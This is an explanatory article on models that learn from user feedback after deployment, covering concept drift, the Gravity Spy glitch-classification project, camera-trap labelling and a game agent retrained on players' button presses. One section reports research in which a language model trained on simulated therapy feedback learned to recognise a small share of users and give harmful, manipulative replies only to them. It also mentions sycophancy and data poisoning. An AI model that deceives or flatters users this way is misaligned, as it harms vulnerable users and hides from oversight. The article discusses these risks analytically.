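# Human-in-the-loop learning after deployment: what happens when models keep learning from their users

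## Why a model in use may need its users' feedback, and how the feedback reaches it

Human-in-the-loop learning after deployment means improving a machine-learning model with the labels, corrections, ratings and reactions of the people who use it. A model is deployed when it is in real use, such as sorting mail, ranking search results, answering questions or suggesting code. Most models learn nothing lasting during deployment. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) until it does well on examples, then freeze the weights and release the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights, and that when a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database.

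Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes what happens in an ordinary office when a deployed model doesn't learn. Staff patch the instructions, close the complaint and later meet the same class of mistake, so the system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. Letting users teach the system is an old solution to this problem. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, presented case studies of systems that learn interactively from their users, and stressed how closely the system and its users come to influence each other. Much of the difficulty of the subject arises because people correct the outputs they see, and those outputs depend on earlier corrections.

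### Two ways a right answer can change

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and right answers, which makes a fixed model less accurate. For example, emails asking for a small customs fee on a waiting parcel might come mostly from couriers for years, until fraudsters copy the wording. Most such emails should then be labelled as fraud, but a filter trained only on the older ones will still label them as legitimate.

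Concept evolution is a change in people's own idea of a category as they see more examples. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term for people who label data, using travel-related web pages as one example of a category. Someone who starts by accepting airlines and hotels will sooner or later come across a shop that sells suitcases, and must then decide what "travel" covers. Labels made before that decision may contradict later ones, which gives the model inconsistent training data. In five experiments, Kulesza and colleagues found that people labelled more consistently with a tool that helped them define and refine the category as they went.

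Similarly, participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), who graded the output of language models, added new criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found the same shift in criteria but questioned whether it showed people refining their standards. They may instead be reacting to the outputs in front of them, which make some criteria feel more relevant than others. If so, part of any correction depends on which outputs the model happened to produce.

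### A worked example

A company receives 1,000 support tickets a day, and a model routes each one to a department. It routes 95% correctly and sends the other 50 to the wrong department. Then the company changes its refund rules, and 10% of the tickets now belong with a new returns team. The model has no category for that team, so it misroutes all 100 of them. It still routes 855 of the other 900 correctly, or 95%. Overall accuracy has dropped from 95% to 85.5%, and daily errors have risen from 50 to 145.

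Suppose users correct one error in twenty. The 145 errors then yield about 7 corrections a day, 5 of them about the new category. These few corrections are enough to reveal a problem. At the same correction rate, users made 2.5 corrections a day before the rule change, and over a week the difference (about 51 against 17 or 18) is unlikely to be due to chance. Repairing the model takes longer than detecting the fault. If it needs 50 examples of the new category, they arrive on day ten, and by then the model has sent an extra 950 tickets to the wrong desk because of the rule change.

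### From a correction to a new version

Turning those corrections into a better model takes five steps: collecting a signal, deciding what it means, updating the model, testing the result, and releasing it. One pass through all five steps is a round.

Feedback can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down, a label or a correction. Implicit feedback is a judgment inferred from what the user does or says next, such as rephrasing a request or keeping an edit. In the ticket office, the 7 corrections are explicit. Clerks also give implicit feedback when they forward a ticket meant for someone else, even though they don't intend it as feedback. If they forward every misrouted ticket, the company has 145 signals a day instead of 7. But clerks also forward tickets because a colleague is less busy. If they do that with 3% of the correctly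 routed ones, about 26 of the day's 171 forwardings wrongly indicate a routing error. Implicit feedback is usually more plentiful than explicit feedback, which only a minority of users give, but it is also more ambiguous.

A person, a rule, the model itself or another model must then decide which interactions the model learns from. A rule might accept a correction once three clerks have made the same one. The selection process has to guard against mistaken and malicious corrections and work out what each correction is about. A customer who writes "this isn't a billing question" may be reporting one misfiled ticket or a missing category. If the model can only choose among existing departments, it will treat every such complaint as a misfiled ticket.

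The lesson then needs somewhere to live, and the choice of place settles how far it spreads and how easily anyone can undo it. Developers can put it in any of these:

- **The weights.** New training can change the model's behaviour everywhere, including where nobody wanted a change. The chief danger is forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model is trained on new data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, cite studies in which language models lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension over successive stages of training, and others in which instruction-following and safety behaviour eroded too. A common precaution is to mix old examples in with the new.
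- **An adapter.** This is a small set of added weights that developers train while the main model stays fixed. Transformer likens it to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for amending a recipe and would never turn the book into a motorcycle manual.
- **Memory.** The system writes the lesson down in an external store and looks it up when it seems relevant. The weights do not change.
- **The list of categories.** In the ticket office the first repair is to add "returns" to the list of departments. Without that entry, no number of corrections can produce the right answer.

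Whether a lesson is stored in memory or in the weights matters most when the lesson turns out to be bad. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that a system can keep memories or weight changes separately for each user or pool them in one central model. Pooling spreads a mistake learned from one user to everybody, while separate storage confines it to that user.

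Testing an update means checking what it broke as well as what it fixed. Suppose the retrained router gets 90 of the 100 returns tickets right but now also sends 30 ordinary billing tickets to the returns team. Accuracy rises from 85.5% to 91.5%, but 30 customers a day are worse off, because their tickets used to reach the right team. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for repeated updates to the planning software of self-driving cars, detects such losses by scoring each update against the version the car started with and counting the cases that got worse. None of the three earlier driving benchmarks and protocols it discusses does either of these things.

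Operators can also release an update gradually. In a shadow release, the new version runs alongside the old one without acting on anything. In a canary release, it serves a small share of users first. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on models that predict how their surroundings will respond to an action, recommends both because "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update". If the warning signs grow, it advises operators to stop the learning, go back to a saved version, narrow the conditions of use or bring in a human reviewer.

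### Should the model keep learning, or should its developers change it?

Everything described so far could work with a loop that developers run a few times a year. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues for a loop that never stops. It discusses reinforcement learning, in which a model (the agent) acts, receives a number that rates the result (the reward), and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to raise that number. In the systems the paper considers, the reward often comes from users, for example when they accept a suggestion or complete a ride.

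Behdin and colleagues start from an earlier definition, which calls a problem continual if the best agents never stop learning. The field's textbook mathematics cannot describe such a problem, because it assumes fixed odds of moving from one state to another. Under that assumption a best policy exists, and an agent that finds it can stop learning. In checkers, for example, a program has provably solved the game, and more learning would not improve its play. Behdin and colleagues instead let what happens next depend on everything that has happened so far, and the agent can never return to exactly the same point. If the world is also too complex for the agent to represent, no policy within its reach is best for every future, and whenever it stops learning, it misses some later improvement. They use the term "measurable deployment" for cases where a reward still arrives after release, and they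 argue that an agent frozen in such a case wastes information it already has.

They name four sources of change after release, and the ticket office could face all of them. The agent's own actions alter its later inputs, as when customers whose tickets go astray start writing longer and angrier ones. The surroundings also change independently, as when complaints about late parcels increase in December. Goals change, for example when managers decide that speed matters more than precision. Finally, new situations arise that no training set contained, such as a fault in a product that did not exist in spring. If developers alternately freeze and retrain a system, its performance declines until somebody notices, then jumps back after retraining. With monthly retraining, a refund rule that changes on the first of the month causes 2,850 extra errors. With a feedback loop that repairs the fault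 once it has 50 examples, the same change would cause about 950.

Their strongest evidence from practice comes from Lyft, the ride-hailing company, which in 2021 began matching drivers to riders with a method that updates itself from the outcome of each match. Lyft's engineers reported millions of additional rides a year and more than $30 million in extra annual revenue, and attributed the gain to adapting online. The result shows that such a system can run a large market at a profit, but it does not separate the benefit of constant updating from that of a better matching method. A completed ride is also an unusually reliable reward signal, because it is clear whether the passenger arrived.

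Behdin and colleagues make two concessions that narrow the dispute considerably. They accept that periodic retraining is also a way of learning, so the disagreement is over whether people or the agent should decide when and how to update. They also limit their claim to cases where the reward "exists and can be trusted". For models that learn from human reactions, the main difficulty is whether the reward can be trusted. A thumbs-up may show that an answer was pleasant rather than good, and if so, an agent that keeps learning to earn more of them will get further from giving good answers.

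The argument against learning after deployment is that it makes a system harder to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues write a system's output for an input x as a draw from a distribution p(· | z, x), where z is the system's internal state, which includes its memories, its weights and the conversation so far. In a frozen system z never changes, so a test result still holds later and for other users. Once the system learns, z depends on which users it has interacted with, and the result may describe a state that no longer exists. Testing again after each step of learning would be ideal, but they consider it infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately to each user. The computer scientist Yejin Choi made the same point at Davos. Transformer reported her saying that students learn that mixing training with testing is "almost a sin", but that models that learn in use do it all the time.

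A second objection is that learning from users can push a model in the wrong direction. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that refuses to write attack software. Some users push back, saying they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies people, it learns that those who push back are usually legitimate and refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it. The same drift can produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests.

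Experiments suggest that a model can learn harmful behaviour even when most users give good feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback in a simulated therapy chat where only some users would reward harmful replies. Even when those users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from context and behave harmfully only with them, so an average over all users would have looked fine. Hostile users can also corrupt a model deliberately. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists data poisoning, the deliberate planting of bad training examples, and accidental loss of safety training as ways a safe model could become unsafe.

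Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed models are not safe either, since they become less accurate as the world changes, and that human intervention has its own risks. They are right about fixed models, as the ticket office shows. But most defenders of fixed models accept updates, provided developers collect the feedback, train a new version and test it before release. This gives developers a stable model to examine and is often no slower than continual learning. A developer who reads the announcement of the new refund rule can add the returns category that afternoon, nine days before the fiftieth correction comes in. Continual learning is worth its risks where changes are too many or too small for anyone to announce, and where the reward is hard to fake. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sketches intermediate arrangements, with a log of every update and a limit on how far the model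 may move from its tested state before somebody tests it again. Medicine already has rules on updating approved models.

### Why improvement is hard to measure

Three months after the refund rule, the company finds that routing accuracy has risen by several points. The loop may have caused the rise, but accuracy could also have risen in any of three ways without updates to the model.

Users adapt to the model. As customers learn which words get a ticket to the right desk, errors in the old categories fall from 5% to 2% and overall accuracy rises from 85.5% to 88.2%, although the model has learned nothing. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, found that experienced users get successful responses more often than newcomers. The Decoder puts the gap at about 5 percentage points, or roughly 4 after controls for task, model, use case and country. Claude judged success from the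 transcripts, and people who had a bad first month may well have left before they counted as experienced, so selection could explain part of the gap. Researchers who retrained a game-playing agent on its players' reactions measured user adaptation more directly.

The mix of users and tasks changes. If a new client sends 1,000 simple password requests a day and the model gets 99% of them right, overall accuracy rises to 92.25%, but existing customers notice no difference. Such shifts are routine. Anthropic found that uses of its chat service became more varied between its January and March 2026 reports, while coding tasks continued to move to automated workflows outside the chat service.

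Dissatisfied users leave, and this is the most misleading of the three problems. Suppose that half of the 100 customers with returns questions give up on the ticket form and telephone instead. The model now gets 855 of 950 tickets right, an accuracy of 90%, and corrections fall from about 7 a day to about 5. Both measures improve because customers the service failed have stopped using the form. Users may also give up only some uses of a model. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed a chatbot's flattery, stopped conversing with it and kept using it for practical chores. The feedback then no longer includes their opinion of its conversation, while people who liked the flattery can still rate it.

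A held-out test removes all three problems. Developers give every version of the model the same set of tasks, which they never use for training, so a higher score means that the model has improved on those tasks. But the test can become outdated. A test set from before the refund rule contains no returns tickets, and the model would have scored 95% on it while getting 85.5% of real tickets right. The company could have staff label a new random sample every week, although 200 tickets would give accuracy only to within about five percentage points either way, and the staff's understanding of the categories may change between samples.

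An A/B test, in which the company gives users one of two versions at random, instead measures whether the new version does better than the old one with real people now. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of customers and the same experience, so a difference between them comes from the version. The comparison has to include everyone assigned to a version, because users who leave can skew the result if the company counts only those who stayed. The result also depends on what the company measures, and a count of thumbs-up ratings shows only which version people like.

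A/B tests are harder to interpret when the models being tested learn from use. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) analyses tests in which the company retrains on data pooled from both groups. Each version then learns partly from the other's users, so the difference between the groups no longer equals the difference the company wants to measure, between everyone using the new version and everyone using the old. Keeping the two groups' data separate prevents this mixing but leaves each version with half the feedback. Lyft used another design, the switchback test, which alternates between policies over time. This works for effects that fade quickly, such as changes in where a city's drivers are, but much less well when what a model has learned stays in its weights after the switch.

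## Volunteers who added new categories: the Gravity Spy project

Gravity Spy is a citizen-science project in which volunteers and a neural network together sort the noise in gravitational-wave detectors. Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time produced by events such as the merger of two black holes. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) looks for them with two US detectors, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Each detector has arms four kilometres long and can detect a change in arm length of a thousandth of a proton's diameter. The detectors are so sensitive that they also pick up passing trains, thunderstorms and radio interference in their own control systems. Short bursts of such noise are called glitches.

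Glitches can hide a gravitational wave or pass for one. A real wave reaches both detectors almost at once, which rules out most glitches, but there are so many that two sometimes coincide by chance. Zevin, Coughlin and colleagues (2016), in *Gravity Spy*, report about a million glitches in the 51.5 days of LIGO's first observing run. The best remedy is to find the cause of a glitch and remove it. To do that, LIGO's staff need to group glitches by shape, because those with the same shape often share a cause. Counting each type also shows whether a repair has worked. Soni, Berry and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data through detector characterization, citizen science and machine learning*, report that after engineers changed how they control the suspended mirrors in January 2020, a common type of glitch caused by stray laser light became about 100 times rarer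 during strong ground motion.

### How the volunteers and the network teach each other

Software finds each glitch and draws it as a spectrogram, an image with time along one axis and frequency along the other. It draws each one four times, in windows from half a second to four seconds long. A neural network then gives the glitch a confidence score for every class and assigns it to the class with the highest score. When the project opened to the public in October 2016, it had 20 classes, including Whistle, Koi Fish and Scattered Light. One of them, None of the Above, was for glitches that fit no other class.

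The project also uses the network's confidence to choose which volunteers see an image. Newcomers get images that the network classified with high confidence, and choose between two easily distinguished classes and None of the Above. As they improve, they unlock more classes and harder images, and the most experienced volunteers get the glitches that neither the network nor other people could classify. New volunteers therefore learn from the network's confident classifications, and their answers are also used to check the network.

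Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023) report an A/B test of this training in a review of the project also titled *Gravity Spy*. One group of volunteers moved up through the levels, while the other was given all the classes from the start. The first group was more accurate and contributed more classifications. Both groups worked with the same system, so the gain came from what the volunteers learned.

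The designers had also planned to promote volunteers for agreeing with the network's confident labels. They dropped this plan because the network was sometimes confident but wrong, and volunteers who corrected it would have been marked down. Promotion depends instead on images that experts have labelled, which made up 40% of what a beginner saw in the original design.

These expert-labelled images also show how far to trust each person. For each class *c*, Zevin, Coughlin and colleagues defined a volunteer's reliability as

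α_c = m_cc / Σ_j m_cj,

where m_cj is the number of images of class *c* that the volunteer labelled as class *j*. Someone who recognises 45 out of 50 Whistles has a reliability of 0.9 for Whistles. The system turns the volunteers' labels into a probability for each class and averages it with the network's. Once the result passes a threshold, the image leaves the project and joins the network's training data.

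The 2016 plan was to retrain the network after every 100 such images, but the review by Zevin and colleagues describes a much slower loop. Retraining was still not fully automatic in 2023. Volunteers' labels contained errors that the team had to learn to measure, and rare classes had too few examples for the network to learn from. LIGO's scientists needed labels almost immediately, so they came to rely on the network's instead of waiting for the volunteers'. In response, the team directed less of the volunteers' effort to confirming known shapes and more to finding new ones.

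### From an odd shape to an official class

Volunteers had already found two new shapes, Paired Doves and Helix, in trials before the launch, and both were among the first 20 classes. Paired Doves mattered because it resembles the signal of two merging objects. During LIGO's second observing run, volunteers found two more shapes, 1080 Lines and 1400 Ripples, which brought the total to 22 classes.

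The best-documented new category came with the detectors' third run, from April 2019 to March 2020. Upgrades before the run had made the detectors more sensitive, and the rate of glitches at Livingston quadrupled. Soni and colleagues interviewed nine volunteers and read the project's forum to reconstruct how one of the new glitch shapes became a category.

During ordinary classification, volunteers kept seeing short arches that matched none of the listed categories. They marked them None of the Above and attached hashtags on the forum. For a while, some people used #crown and others used #sparrow or #serpent, and they argued over which images belonged under which name. One experienced member tried to separate the groups by counting bursts, and noted that one subset had seven bursts in four seconds.

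Volunteers then looked for more examples with a search tool, which takes one glitch and returns those closest to it in the network's internal representation of images. The tool could therefore help them collect examples of a shape the network had no label for. They checked the frequency and duration of the results, plotted when the shape appeared, and read the public logbooks of LIGO's engineers for possible causes.

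In March 2019 a volunteer proposed a glitch class called "Sparrows", which became the Crown class. The proposal followed a template, with a typical image, a description (bursts of about 0.2 seconds between 25 and 40 hertz, often repeating) and a link to a collection of examples. Moderators checked that it was complete and new, and LIGO's experts then considered where the glitch came from and whether it was common enough to need a class. The experts can turn down a proposal if the glitch belongs to an existing class or is very rare. The glitch in a proposed "Falcon" class, for example, had appeared only during two hours on one day in June 2017.

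LIGO staff had noticed the same noise at Livingston in late 2018 and called it Fast Scattering. They had sensors that recorded ground motion, while the volunteers worked mainly from images. The agreement between the two groups is good evidence that the category reflects something in the detector and not just how the volunteers chose to group shapes. However, the two efforts were not completely separate, since at least one volunteer quoted a staff log entry about the noise.

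The process depends on a few committed people. By 2023 the project had more than 32,000 registered users and 7.4 million classifications. But the median volunteer had made two classifications before leaving, and fewer than 12% had ever posted on the forum. Volunteers had drafted over 30 proposals, but few scientists had time to review them, so some went unanswered for many months.

### Retraining, and accuracy on old and new classes

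To teach the network the new shape, LIGO's experts picked 400 examples that the old network had labelled Scattered Light, all from days of strong ground motion. They also added a class of their own, Low-frequency Blip, with 630 examples that the old network had called Blips. They added 300 more examples of an existing class, Tomte, so that the network would learn to tell it apart from the similar Low-frequency Blip. They renamed the original Scattered Light class Slow Scattering and removed None of the Above from the network, though volunteers could still choose it. With two classes added and one removed, the total rose from 22 to 23.

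| Version of the network | Classes | Change | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2016 | 20 | | 97.1% |
| Retrained with second-run classes | 22 | 1080 Lines and 1400 Ripples added | 98.2% |
| Retrained after the third run | 23 | Fast Scattering and Low-frequency Blip added, None of the Above removed | 98.8% |
| New design for the fourth run | 23 | Same classes | 94.1% |

The developers scored each version on different images, so the last column does not show whether accuracy rose or fell. Soni and colleagues tested the retrained network on the new classes, and it recognised all 100 Fast Scattering glitches and 79 of 80 Low-frequency Blips. But this test was easy, because they had chosen its images by much the same rules as the training examples. To check whether the network had got worse at the old classes, they compared the old and new labels on a fifth of the third run's data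 and inspected images where the label had changed. Scoring both versions on the same held-out test would have measured forgetting directly, but they did not do this.

Wu, Zevin and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Advancing Glitch Classification in Gravity Spy*. They trained the earlier network and their own new design on the same images and tested both on another 3,538. The earlier network classified 90.6% correctly and the new one 94.1%. The earlier network's accuracy on the recently added classes was within the range of its accuracy on the old ones. It scored 88.4% on Fast Scattering and 92.6% on Low-frequency Blip, both recent additions, compared with 98.0% on Blip and 77.2% on Repeating Blips. Its lowest score was 52%, on Wandering Line, an original class with only 25 training images. The new design raised that to 74% but barely changed the results on the two newest classes.

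Even this test probably overstates the accuracy of both networks. The correct labels came from volunteers and an earlier version of the network, and Wu and colleagues kept only images on which both were more than 90% confident. That removed 15.5% of the data, presumably including many of the hardest cases, and any mistake that the volunteers and the earlier network shared counts as correct. All the images also came from the third run, so the scores don't measure the network's accuracy on the fourth.

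### What happened to the old labels

Adding a class makes some earlier labels wrong, even though they were the best available at the time. When Soni and colleagues used the retrained network to reclassify glitches from the third run, 42% of the Livingston glitches in their sample received a new label, compared with 11% at Hanford, where the ground is quieter. Before the retraining, Scattered Light made up 40.3% of Livingston's confidently labelled glitches and None of the Above 12.2%. Afterwards, Fast Scattering was the most common class at 27.1%, followed by Slow Scattering at 23.2%, so anyone using the same recordings to find Livingston's main source of noise would have reached a different answer.

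The relabelling did not cover the first two observing runs. Glanzer, Banagiri and colleagues (2022) published labels for all three runs in *Data quality up to the third observing run of Advanced LIGO*, using the 22-class network for the first two and the 23-class network for the third. A Low-frequency Blip from 2017 could therefore only appear under an older name, and a researcher who compares the runs class by class may mistake a change of labels for a change in the detector.

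The labels also depend on whose examples the network learns from. Soni and colleagues trained a second version on 265 Crowns that volunteers had collected. The version trained by experts recognised more than 99% of the Crowns as Fast Scattering, but the volunteers' version recognised only about 85% of the Fast Scattering glitches as Crowns and labelled most of the rest Slow Scattering. Most of the volunteers' examples came from a test period just before the third run, because the project had uploaded those images first. These examples included few loud glitches, so the network learned a narrower version of the category even though the volunteers had understood it.

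In Gravity Spy, the detectors changed at the same time as people's understanding of them, so concept drift and concept evolution are hard to tell apart. Laboratory experiments can keep the material fixed. In their 2014 work on structured labelling, Kulesza and colleagues had machine-learning experts label the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only about 81% of the second labels matched the first, even though the experts knew how much a model depends on consistent data. Some of the mismatches were no doubt due to carelessness rather than a change of mind, but both affect a model trained on the labels in the same way.

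An ordinary labelling tool records only a yes or a no. Their structured labelling tool also lets people sort the pages within each answer into named groups, so they can reconsider doubtful cases together. In the travel example, a labeller could group the suitcase shops and, on deciding later that they don't count, move the whole group at once, so that the new decision applies to earlier labels as well as later ones. Gravity Spy's hashtags and collections do something similar for unfamiliar shapes, but they could not help with the thousands of Fast Scattering glitches already filed under Scattered Light, because nobody had grouped those separately.

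### When the network is confident and wrong

The team removed the None of the Above category from the network because so many different shapes had ended up in it. As Glanzer and colleagues explain, they thought it more effective for the network to give an unfamiliar glitch a low confidence score. But at the start of the fourth run, in May 2023, some unfamiliar glitches got high scores. Over three days, the Hanford detector recorded a new kind of glitch, a thin line near 589 hertz. The earlier network labelled all 267 examples Whistle, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

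A confident mistake like this is hard to catch because images with high scores go to beginners, and Whistle was one of the first two classes they learned. Volunteers nevertheless noticed that the network was labelling a new glitch as a Whistle. According to the review by Zevin and colleagues, they found the error shortly before the scientists did. Volunteers would not have seen these images if the system had shown them only those it labelled with low confidence.

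Wu and colleagues tried to make the network's confidence more honest with a method called label smoothing. Normally, training pushes the score for the right class towards 1 and all others towards 0. Smoothing replaces this target *y* with

q = (1 − β)y + βu,

where *u* spreads the probability evenly over all classes and β sets how much to spread. With their best value, β = 0.3, and 23 classes, the target for the right class drops to about 0.71 and each of the others rises to about 0.01. The network then has no reason to become almost certain, and it also loses less when a training label is wrong. The new design still had no correct label for the 589-hertz glitch, but it called 195 of the 267 examples Whistle with an average confidence of only 46%, and gave the rest other labels with even lower scores. Scores that low tell people that an image needs a closer look.

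*Automatic classification pipeline for glitches in the Virgo detector*, a 2026 paper on LIGO's partner detector in Italy, still describes Gravity Spy's classifier as prone to overconfidence. It adds that some of Virgo's glitches may not belong to any of the classes, in which case neither the label nor the confidence would be reliable.

New glitch shapes also continue to appear faster than the project can deal with them. In *Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science*, Mackenzie, Berry and colleagues (2025) reviewed two classes that volunteers had proposed. The first, Vibration, was proposed in May 2019, and the project decided to add it six years later. The network had mostly classified these glitches as Scattered Light or Scratchy, but 90% of the Livingston examples coincided with thunderstorms. The volunteers had suggested three subtypes. Mackenzie and colleagues merged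 them because they often occurred within seconds of each other, which volunteers could not see because the site showed them only the date. The second class, Photon Calibrator Meadow, described a glitch from a fault that had lasted less than an hour. The volunteers had correctly identified the cause, but the project turned the class down for now because engineers had fixed the fault and an empty category would confuse people and the network.

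*GSpyNetTree-O4* (2026) describes a related tool for checking possible gravitational-wave signals. The tool's developers added three glitch classes, including Fast Scattering, again because those glitches recurred so often.

The mix of familiar glitches changes too. Ferreira, González and Salas (2025), in *Analysis of LIGO glitches*, grouped glitches from the first part of the fourth run by similarity, without preset classes. At Livingston, a group of low-frequency arches grew from a minority of the sample in early summer 2023 to nearly 80% in November, as ground motion increased towards winter. Their method needs no labels, so it cannot give a new glitch an old name, but it divided Livingston's glitches into only three groups, one of which combined Blips, Koi Fish and Tomtes. People still had to look at the images to identify the groups.

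### Labelling only what the model is unsure of

Wildlife researchers face a similar problem with camera traps, which photograph whatever animal walks past. In *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021) aimed to minimise human labelling. Their model labelled pictures from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique, and people reviewed only the pictures it had labelled with low confidence. The researchers then retrained the model on the human labels and its own high-confidence labels.

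The model first learned 26 categories, and a second batch of images raised the number to 41. People had to label only 21.3% of that batch. The updated model averaged 77.2% accuracy across all the categories and 68.1% on the 15 new ones. A conventional model, retrained with human labels for every image, reached 75.8% and 63.9%. Leaving most of the labeling to the model did not reduce accuracy in this test. The updated model's average was lower than the 81.2% of the first period, but it now had more categories to separate, some with few images.

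Miao and colleagues created the "periods" by randomly dividing one collection of images, rather than using two seasons, and kept 15 categories out of the first part. The animals, cameras and landscape were therefore otherwise the same. The categories were also settled in advance. A labeller who sees a leopard for the first time already has a name for it, whereas Gravity Spy's volunteers had to decide whether crowns, sparrows and serpents were one category or three.

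Accepting a model's confident labels without review saves work but risks missing new categories, which Gravity Spy's volunteers partly guard against. In the second batch, the model confidently gave an old name to about a quarter of the images from new categories, so no person checked them and the model trained on the errors. Miao and colleagues later ran the system on 623,333 new photographs, which included two species it had never seen. It flagged 20 of the 24 pictures of African wild dogs and 4 of the 5 of leopards. It also accepted 78.7% of its labels, roughly 490,000, without review. Experts checked 1,000 of these and found that 88.6% were right. At that rate, about 56,000 of the accepted labels were wrong. Miao and colleagues recommend that experts regularly check a random sample of the confident labels so that errors do not build up over successive rounds of training.

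## A game-playing agent retrained on its players' reactions

Gravity Spy's volunteers tell the network what an image shows, but people watching a software agent at work usually give it less information, perhaps only that its last move was good or bad. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) retrained an agent on such reactions over eleven rounds with real people and measured how much of the improvement came from the people rather than the agent.

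The agent plays CerealBar, a game in which two partners walk around a small 3D world collecting cards. They select a card by stepping on it, and score a point for each set of three cards with different colours, shapes and counts. The leader, always a person in this study, sees the whole map and types instructions. The follower, always the agent, sees only what lies ahead and carries the instructions out. The agent could step forward or backward, turn left or right, or stop, which ended the instruction. While the agent moved, the leader could press an approve or disapprove button. The leader could also break off a hopeless attempt with a reboot button, which counted as disapproval.

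The first agent learned from 8,790 instructions in games between two people. After each round of play, Suhr and Artzi trained a new agent from scratch on those games plus all the feedback collected so far. Retraining on all the data helps prevent forgetting, but the dataset grows every round.

### From button presses to rewards

Training needs a reward for each action, but players pressed the buttons whenever they liked, and slightly late, because people take time to react. The rule gives action *i* the reward

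r_i = sgn Σ f_j, summed over every press *j* with s_i < t_j − d ≤ s_(i+1).

Here f_j is +1 for an approval and −1 for a disapproval, and t_j is the time of the press. The player saw action *i* begin at time s_i and the next action begin at s_(i+1). The constant d, 0.2 seconds, shifts each press earlier to allow for reaction time. sgn keeps only the sign of the sum, so five disapprovals count the same as one. If there are no presses in the window, or they cancel out, the action gets no reward of its own.

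The best delay varies with the set-up. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical lag of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports success with a delay of just over a second.

Only 63.1% of actions received feedback directly. To use more of the data, Suhr and Artzi gave each action without a reward the reward of the next action that had one, provided it came within the next eight actions. They did not pass back the reward from a stop that the player disapproved of, presumably because the moves before a badly timed stop may have been fine. They also removed two common sources of error. If the agent selected or deselected a card and the player disapproved, they dropped the actions that followed. If a player approved a step that completed an invalid set, they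 dropped that step and its reward.

In an invented example, a player types "turn left and get the red card", and the card lies three steps ahead after the turn. Acting once per second, the agent turns left, takes two steps, wrongly turns right, takes another step and stops.

| Action | Begins at | Presses credited to it | Own reward | Reward after passing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 s | none | none | +1 |
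| Forward | 1 s | approve at 2.1 s | +1 | +1 |
| Forward | 2 s | none | none | −1 |
| Turn right | 3 s | disapprove at 3.5 s and 3.9 s | −1 | −1 |
| Forward | 4 s | none | none | none |
| Stop | 5 s | disapprove at 5.6 s | −1 | −1 |

The player pressed approve just after the second step began, but the 0.2-second shift correctly assigns the approval to the first step. The second step was also right, but it gets the −1 from the wrong turn that followed. The last step gets no reward because only a disapproved stop comes after it, so it is excluded from the training data.

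Passing rewards back can therefore punish good moves. Suhr and Artzi checked 100 instructions by hand and found that about 7% of rewards were wrong. Passing rewards back did not raise this error rate, and it increased the share of actions with a reward to 82.2%.

### From rewards to a new agent

The training treats each action as a contextual bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine. In such a problem the learner sees a situation, picks an action and receives a reward at once, and training ignores whatever the action leads to later. Fuller kinds of reinforcement learning also credit an action with later rewards, but they generally need more data, and here every game cost money. For each stored action, training moves the agent's weights in the direction

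Δ = c · r · ∇ log π(a | x, o; θ).

The action is *a*, the instruction is *x*, *o* is what the agent could observe, and *r* is the reward. The weights of the agent in training are θ, and π(a | x, o; θ) is the probability that this agent gives to the action. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. A reward of +1 therefore makes the action more likely in that situation, and −1 makes it less likely. The coefficient *c* is

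c = min(1, π(a | x, o; θ) / π(a | x, o; θ_old)),

where θ_old are the weights of the agent that originally took the action. Moves from the games between two people count as correct, with *r* and *c* both set to 1.

The ratio inside *c* is a propensity weight, which corrects for training on off-policy data (data from an earlier version of the agent) rather than on-policy data (data from the version now in training). If the new agent is half as likely as the old one to turn right at some spot, a right turn in the old data should count half as much.

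The weight also keeps disapproval from ruining the agent. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training without the weight can keep lowering the logarithm for disapproved actions indefinitely, and these actions come to dominate training. With the weight, as long as the ratio is below 1, c · ∇ log π equals ∇π / π_old, so training lowers the probability itself, which cannot go below zero. Suppose the old agent gave the mistaken right turn in the example a probability of 0.6. When the new agent gives it 0.3, *c* is 0.5, and when the new agent gives it 0.06, *c* is 0.1. Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021), in *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, found that training on negative examples without this weight produced a "largely unusable system".

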